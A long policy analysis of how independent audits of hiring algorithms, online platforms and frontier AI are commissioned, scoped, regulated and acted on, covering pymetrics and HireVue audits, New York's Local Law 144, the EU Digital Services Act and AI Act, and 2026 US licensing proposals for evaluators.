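*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes unusually careful terms for an audit of pymetrics. The company paid the full cost through a grant to the auditors' university before it received the findings. The auditors could publish anything except source code, data and internal manuals, after giving the company 30 days to fix any faults. They kept their tests secret from pymetrics and put their contract and budget online. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* reports that pymetrics also required the auditors to promise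 not to take jobs with its competitors. This promise protected the company's secrets, but a promise not to work for pymetrics would have done more for the audit's independence.

The auditors received the code from seven completed client projects, and the data from one of them. They found that the software applied the four-fifths rule correctly and didn't use race or sex to train its models. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by corrupting the data, and failed. A data scientist could have skipped the checks and released a biased model, but pymetrics' policy required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague. The auditors concluded that the company had passed the audit.

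Their questions were narrow, however. Before starting, they agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule or the groups to which pymetrics applied it, and not to test combinations of race and sex. An invented example shows what such a test can miss:

| Group | Applicants | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 60 |
| White women | 100 | 40 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 |
| Black women | 100 | 60 |

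This software recommends exactly half of the men, half of the women, half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants. An auditor who tested sex and race separately would truthfully report no difference. But the software recommends white women and Black men only two-thirds as often as white men and Black women, well below the 80% ratio.

The auditors also did not investigate whether the games predict job performance. Passing the four-fifths rule does not show that they do, because a program that chose applicants at random would usually pass too.

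Wilson and colleagues state these limits plainly, and there were reasons for some of them. For example, pymetrics was interested in studying combinations of race and sex, but feared legal disputes if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators had not set. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper says they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote the original report, which is online with one section redacted. A careful reader can find out what the audit covered, but a client who hears only that pymetrics passed an independent audit may think it covered much more.

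### How HireVue described its audit

ORCAA audited HireVue in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explains that its auditors read HireVue's documents and asked HireVue's staff, a client, a researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software might fail. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word about which improvements the company had made.

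The process still uncovered a problem with how HireVue's software set aside recorded answers for a person to score. It set aside about 5% of answers, but the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers, and then let the software score such answers.

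The dispute was about what HireVue told the public. ORCAA had examined only the ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. It wrote that this was not a comprehensive audit and that the case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. HireVue (2021) nevertheless announced that ORCAA had audited "a representative use case". It also quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but inserted the company's name where ORCAA had written only "The assessments", which made a finding about one product read like a finding about all of them.

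ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which can predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales. Brookings says the audit missed the types of model most likely to be biased. HireVue could argue that its other products might have done better, since ORCAA had encouraged it to choose a challenging case, but these omissions weaken that argument.

HireVue's announcement also mentioned that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments. The company had begun this change before the audit, and was still removing facial analysis from older models as they came up for annual review. Headlines such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) could easily give the impression that the audit was responsible.

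Brookings notes that both audit teams were paid, but the more thorough one was made up of academics who had other sources of income. Two audits are too few to show that this outside income made the audit more thorough. Pymetrics also gave its auditors code and data, and that access alone would explain much of the difference in thoroughness.

### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city must get an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool.

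The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defines an independent auditor as one capable of objective and impartial judgement. The auditor cannot have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it also cannot have an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, a direct financial interest in either, or a material indirect one. However, the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor. Pymetrics paid its auditor before seeing the results, but nothing requires employers or vendors to do so.

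The auditor must mainly calculate each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 men and 75 women. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, so the women's impact ratio is 25 ÷ 30, or about 0.83. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can comply by publishing it, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

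For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can be very different from the share that gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

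The ratio also doesn't cover age or disability, or measure whether the tool chooses good employees. Auditors may omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Managers may also treat groups differently after the tool has finished, as with the supermarket's CV software.

The rules leave other important decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists these as how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, so an auditor hired by an employer may have no direct access to the model or its training data.

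### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Three auditors, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

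Many of these ratios are unreliable because applicants often don't state their race or sex. Suppose the job with 400 male and 300 female applicants had another 100 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 75 out of 400, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.83 to about 0.63.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where they could calculate the possible effect, 70% of the impact ratios might have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data had belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The figure would be 28% if those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

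Some audits may not have measured the tool's effect. When an employer has too few records, the law lets the auditor use test data instead, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are equally likely to favour any group, so an auditor who met every rule on independence could still use them and find no bias in a very biased tool.

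Auditors can also combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that companies including JetBlue and Pfizer had published reports on HireVue's tools with identical results. DCI had done all the audits. Combining records can make the figures more reliable, and may be the innocent explanation for the identical results. But employers set different cut-off scores, and an applicant to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the published result is based on JetBlue's records.

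Companies still present these audits as broad assurances. BABL AI now audits pymetrics every year, and pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* says the audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". The audit can help an employer comply with Local Law 144, but impact ratios alone cannot establish that a tool complies with anti-discrimination laws.

### The employers that published nothing

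In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching websites for the audits and notices that the law requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

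The others may not all have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

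Outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Most employers in their sample hire Cornell graduates, so the rate at which employers publish audits may differ for other kinds of work.

Employers may also be choosing which results to publish. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found, because their figure is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, and each audit contains many ratios. But auditors said in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report with two low ratios from its website before the students began their search.

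An employer can have a financial reason to keep an audit report private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for non-compliance at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Publishing a low ratio could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs far more. An independent auditor may have reported the low ratio honestly, but applicants learn nothing from it if the employer keeps the report private.

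### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an assessment of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read their procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies.

DCWP had found one problem at the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The helpline also misrouted 75% of the test calls about hiring tools, so they never reached DCWP.

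Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer, and that some of the 17 potential violations concerned the independence of auditors. They write for DCI, which sells these audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement.

Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had found published audits for all 32 companies. The comparison therefore shows that DCWP missed possible faults in published audits, but not how many employers illegally published no audit.

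DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to commit to investigating all 17 potential violations. Relying on complaints is a serious weakness, because rejected applicants may not know that software was involved, and their complaints may never reach DCWP.

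Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller later concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

Local Law 144 remains in force, and the city may now enforce it more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Automated decision-making is one of DCWP's priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

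### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. These services must explain their moderation decisions, keep a public archive of advertisements, and assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

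The Act's rules on business ties are more detailed than New York's. In the 12 months before the audit, an auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result.

These rules still permit close relationships. An auditor may sell the platform unrelated services and may audit it for up to ten years, compared with three for pollution auditors in Gujarat. The accounting firm EY audited Meta and Google in the first round under the Act, and it also audits both companies' financial accounts. An unwelcome finding about Facebook could therefore endanger EY's much larger relationship with Meta.

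A platform must by law let auditors see all relevant data, enter its premises and question its staff, and it must not try to influence the audit improperly. The European Commission's delegated regulation on audits, which supplements the Act, requires a high but not absolute level of assurance and covers access to algorithmic systems. Platforms must also give auditors a description of their internal controls and the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance.

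An auditor who adopts those benchmarks may let the platform decide what counts as compliance, especially with the duty to reduce risks to society. The Act requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures but doesn't say how much risk may remain. For example, an auditor could confirm that a platform followed its own plan to protect children without establishing whether children were any safer.

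The auditor reaches a positive, positive with comments or negative conclusion on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. It must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators get the full text.

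Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms, including KPMG for TikTok and FTI Consulting for X, did much of the work. Holistic AI, one of the main auditors under New York's law, audited Wikipedia. The Act lets auditors decline to reach a conclusion if they explain why, and some declined on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was cautious, but an independent opinion would have been most useful on those duties.

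In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, before anyone had completed an audit under the Act, so the case did not begin with an auditor's findings.

### Comparing the two laws

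| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must get an audit | Employers that judge their own tools to be covered | Platforms and search engines that the Commission names publicly |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The employer or vendor | The platform |
| Main limits on the auditor's ties | No part in making or using the tool, and no job with or significant financial interest in the employer or vendor | No related services for a year before or after, no fee that depends on the result, and at most ten consecutive years |
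| Scope | Impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity | The platform's main duties under the Act, including reducing risks to society |
| Auditor's access | Largely left to the auditor to arrange | A legal right to relevant data, premises and answers |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The report, without confidential information |
| Response to a bad result | None required | Adopt the recommendations or justify refusing |
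| Greatest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Stricter rules on auditors' independence would do little to fix the most serious problems in New York. A fully independent auditor would still calculate a ratio at the median when the employer uses a much higher cut-off, and still could not make the employer publish the results. The European law has a broader scope, but its vaguer standards leave more to the auditor's judgement, so independence matters more there and letting platforms choose their own auditors is a greater weakness. The experiment in Gujarat, which changed who chose and paid the auditors and rechecked their work, gives reason to doubt that banning fees tied to results is enough.

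A missing audit is easier to notice under the European law than under New York's, because the Commission names the platforms that must publish one. New York could get much of this benefit by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive and a ban on overwriting old audits, which would make it harder for an employer to withdraw an embarrassing report unnoticed.

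## Who licenses and checks the evaluators

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money, publish its contract and keep staff with conflicts of interest off a job. But it cannot stop a less careful rival from offering the developer an easier assessment, force the developer to open its records, or make anyone fix the problems it finds. New York City's enforcement agency overlooked potential violations, including some that concerned the auditors' independence.

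Financial auditing has the longest experience of supervising people who check companies. The table compares the supervision of auditors of American public companies with the usual situation for evaluators of frontier AI.

| What evaluators cannot secure alone | Auditors of US public companies | Evaluators of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry standards | Firms must register with an oversight board | Anyone can offer evaluations |
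| Inspection of their work | The board inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years | Nobody has this job |
| Protected access | Company officers break the law if they mislead an auditor | Access usually depends on the developer's permission |
| Sanctions | The board can fine firms or ban them | A bad evaluator may lose its reputation |
| A duty to act on findings | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally rejects accounts that an auditor has refused to approve | Developers mostly decide for themselves |

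### How well the oversight of accountants works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron, seems to have removed some bad auditors. More than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 reforms, and the accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that these firms had done worse work on average than those that stayed.

However, the board has not made auditing reliable. In its 2023 inspections, it found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. It chooses many audits for review because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. In 2024 the SEC permanently barred the firm BF Borgers, whose failures to follow the board's standards had affected more than 1,500 filings. The board had registered and inspected the firm while this was going on.

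Auditors can also exploit their relationships with the inspectors. KPMG hired people from the board, and its staff obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, then revised their paperwork for some of them. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges over this and over cheating in its internal exams. A body that inspects AI evaluators would face the same risk, since it would probably recruit from the evaluators and lose staff to them.

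Secrecy rules and political opposition also weaken the board. By law, it cannot publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board as part of a budget bill, though the Senate removed that provision. The board can punish lenient auditors, but companies still choose and pay their auditors, which is the main reason for the leniency.

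### European rules for certifying high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act already has a licensing system for some evaluators, called notified bodies, which member states approve to check high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The rule on competitors is stricter than AEF-1, which does not prohibit control by them. A notified body also needs liability insurance and cannot do consulting work that would compromise its judgement. National authorities monitor these bodies and can suspend or withdraw their approval.

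The provider can still usually choose its notified body, and it pays for the work. More importantly, most stand-alone high-risk systems don't need a notified body. Only some biometric ones do, such as certain face recognition tools. The Act classifies hiring software as high-risk but lets the provider assess its own product, so the vendor of the CV-scoring model would not need an outside evaluator. Products such as medical devices may need a notified body under other laws.

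These duties do not apply yet. The rules for notified bodies took effect in August 2025, and the main rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before that deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

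Europe has used notified bodies for other products for decades, but strict rules on their ties to companies can fail to prevent fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, visited the factory eight times over about ten years but announced each visit in advance, and it neither tested the implants nor checked PIP's business records. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or check business records unless they had evidence of a problem. An independent certifier that relied on a company's paperwork was therefore easy to deceive. The unannounced back-checks in Gujarat addressed this weakness.

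### European rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which commits them to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. The two main exceptions are when a developer's model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process, and when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator but failed to find one. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

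Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating a full evaluation after every minor update would waste scarce staff time, and a developer can't appoint a suitable evaluator if none is available. But the developer is the first to judge whether its models are similar enough and whether the evaluators who applied were good enough. A public list of approved evaluators would make the second exception harder to abuse.

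Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The duties in the Act apply anyway, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that break them. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require the developer to provide access, including to source code. Those experts would depend on the Commission for their appointment, but the developer could not lawfully deny them access for being critical.

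### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certification of management systems

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. It supplements a general standard for certification bodies, which requires them to be impartial and bars them from certifying a management system soon after advising on it. National accreditation bodies can check whether a certifier meets these requirements.

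The companies themselves receive certificates under a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001. To earn one, a company must show that it has a suitable system for identifying risks, assigning responsibilities and correcting mistakes. The certificate does not mean that any particular model is safe. The CV vendor could have an excellent procedure for recording complaints and still sell software that underrates people with career gaps, because rejected applicants never learn whom to complain to.

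ISO/IEC 42006 therefore provides an entry standard and some inspection, but only for one kind of audit. No comparable standard exists for people who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Writing one would be difficult because evaluators still disagree about which tests work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A licensing body could instead give applicants systems with known faults and see how many they find. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a similar proficiency test, modelled on those for forensic laboratories.

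### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
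2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed known problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The fourth layer makes someone responsible for acting, which most arrangements for outside evaluation don't do. But the committee belongs to the company, and the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

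In December the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

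The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have settled the standards those auditors will check them against. If a company writes its own standards, its auditor may only be able to confirm that the company did what it chose to do. Because the deadline is short, companies will also probably turn to evaluators they already know.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and certified Anthropic's management system in 2025, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring her firm business. She is still right about the gap, because Anthropic could presumably name Accenture as its external auditor,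 despite their joint products, and claim to have kept its promise.

### How an independent verification organisation would work

Several American proposals would give private evaluators a formal role as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is a private body, licensed by government, that certifies whether AI systems meet set standards. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes in detail how such a system should work, though most of the current bills cover only parts of it:

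1. **Licence.** An organisation applies to a public body and shows that it has the expertise, independence and methods to do the work.
2. **Remit.** Lawmakers decide which systems need certification. The same model might need it for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.
3. **Plan.** Before testing, the IVO records its question, the version of the system, the people affected, its methods and the evidence it needs. If the developer refuses to supply something, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
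4. **Testing.** The IVO reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. It can conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so a company gains nothing by withholding records.
5. **Correction.** The company fixes the problems or disputes them, and the IVO tests the system again.
6. **Certification.** The IVO publishes a statement that covers only the version and use it examined. A hospital's certificate for the CV model would not apply to the supermarket.
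7. **Loss of certification or licence.** A major change to the system requires a new assessment. An IVO can lose its licence if it is no longer independent or its methods become obsolete, as an Ohio bill proposes.

The third step needs to bind suppliers as well as their customers. In Michigan, the agency that pays unemployment benefits relied on a private company for data about its software. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data on request, which delayed the audit. The supermarket would be in a similar position if an IVO asked how its vendor had trained the CV model.

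Private IVOs could probably recruit specialists faster than a government agency could, and rival IVOs might invent better tests. The government would still set the standards and could remove a bad IVO. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, found that 67% of Americans surveyed had a positive impression of them. Most respondents probably knew little about IVOs beforehand, so the survey's wording may have strongly affected their answers.

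The main danger is that evaluators will compete for clients by being lenient, as in other markets where companies choose their own auditors. Licensing helps only if the licensing body finds out which evaluators are lenient. Suppose an independent verification organisation certifies 50 hiring systems a year, ten of which should have failed. If the licensing body retested five of the 50 at random, it would have a 69% chance of including at least one of the ten. This could strongly deter leniency if a bad certificate put the evaluator's licence at risk.

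Sampling would work less well for frontier models, because an IVO might certify only three or four a year. The licensing body would have to examine nearly every certificate, which would require much of the expertise that IVOs are supposed to supply. Assigning IVOs to developers, perhaps by lottery among those with the right skills, would address the problem more directly. Compulsory insurance is another option, but it works poorly for very large or hidden harms.

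### The American laws and bills of 2026

The table, based on *Key Institutional Considerations*, compares the main measures as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who licenses evaluators | Whom they would evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Nobody has to have an evaluation |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | The Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot of up to five IVOs | Companies that volunteer |
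| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | The law names no licensing body | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | The state's attorney general | Nobody has to have an evaluation |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft from June 2026 | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Developers of frontier models, twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | The Commerce Department | Very large frontier developers, twice a year |

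California will license evaluators, though developers will not have to use them. Illinois will require developers to use auditors who are competent and financially independent, but nobody licenses these auditors, so it is unclear who would notice if they did not meet those requirements. A second California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which would at least show who they are.

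In Connecticut, a certificate can help a company defend a civil case, which gives companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation. This could increase the number of evaluations, but it also makes a certificate from a lenient evaluator more valuable. The Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might encourage cautious firms to enter the market, but it would remove one way of punishing careless ones, so the licensing body would have to inspect IVOs more closely.

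Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. That choice is reasonable because there is no agreement on what a good evaluator must be able to do, and licensing them too soon could exclude newcomers with better methods. But unless another rule prevented it, a developer could hire an evaluator with few qualifications or close commercial ties to it. A temporary licence with simple conditions, such as disclosure of all business with developers, would address the uncertainty better than no licence.

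The draft would also let officials intervene only if they convinced a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An evaluator might find good evidence that a model was becoming harder to control but be unable to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Unfair hiring would be outside the bill's scope, however many people it affected.

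### The January 2026 audit proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed plan for a profession of frontier auditors. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, led work on the paper at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from the plan, though the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

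Under the plan, auditors would examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

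- **AAL-1** represents the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this as the minimum for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and covers risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
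- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still fewer of the company's claims for granted. Neither this level nor the next is technically feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

These levels would make it harder to present a short test as a full audit. A buyer who saw "AAL-1" on a report would know that the auditors had trusted much of what the company told them. However, the levels measure how thoroughly the auditors checked, and buyers might easily mistake a high level for a good result. An AAL-4 audit could show beyond doubt that a company was taking an unacceptable risk.

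To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but would let auditing start while companies still pay them directly. Audit conclusions would expire automatically once an important assumption behind them was no longer true.

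To enforce these rules, AVERI's paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. It would set entry standards for auditors, inspect them and impose sanctions such as revoking their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. Pressure on developers would come mostly from other sources, such as government contracts that require an audit. A developer that didn't need those contracts would have less reason to act on a bad report.

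### Government institutes as evaluators

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. But both the American and British institutes rely largely on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The British institute (AISI) aims to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI is, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It has no legal power to approve or block a model.

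In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the US government review the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. The administration completed the framework for these reviews by August but did not publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to make it public. Some details of tests for weapons risks should stay secret, but outsiders need to know the basic terms to tell what a review covered and what happens if a model does badly.

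The US centre involved in this framework is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that its director was hired and fired within days in April and that the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress has asked why.

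Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an earlier report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

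Officials could change the centre's findings. Nobody has shown that they have, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the centre no longer publishes its reports. The Great American AI Act would also have the centre license IVOs. Private evaluators might then learn that criticising a company the administration favoured could endanger their licences.

Britain's institute has faced milder political influence. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, a priority ministers are entitled to set. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. The partnership gives ministers a reason to prefer good news about Anthropic, though there is no evidence that it softened any test of the company's models. A fixed term for the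 director, secure funding and a right to publish would give the institute some protection from ministers.

### Whether developers respond to findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* offers the best available evidence on what happens after an evaluation. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies.

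The researchers judged that 179 of the 211 findings met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific, proportionate public response from the company that was explicitly linked to the finding, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

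Developers may have acted on some of the 154 findings. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, especially if an announcement would help attackers, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share without a response would fall from 86% to 43%. The researchers also had to judge which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate. Because they studied published reports, they could not count problems that evaluators raised privately and developers fixed before release. Casper had already argued for stronger oversight as a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

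The study therefore cannot establish how often developers act, but it does show that the public usually cannot find out. This is a serious problem in itself, because someone who reads an alarming evaluation of a model has no easy way to learn whether the current version still has the same fault.

### Independence without a duty to act

Findings that nobody has to act on can still be useful. A supermarket might stop using a CV-screening model after reading an unfavourable report, a journalist might investigate, and a rejected applicant might use the report in court. Developers may also take more care if they expect an outsider to publish its findings. These effects are weaker when customers have few alternatives, or when the people at risk are not customers and so cannot protect themselves by cancelling a subscription, as in an engineered pandemic.

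A rough calculation shows how much the developer's response matters. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. A very independent evaluator finds and publishes 80, but the developer fixes only 14% of them, the share of significant findings with a documented response in the Belfer study. About 11 faults are fixed. If a weaker evaluator finds only 40 but a regulator makes the developer fix 90% of those, 36 are fixed. With both the more independent evaluator and the regulator, 72 would be fixed.

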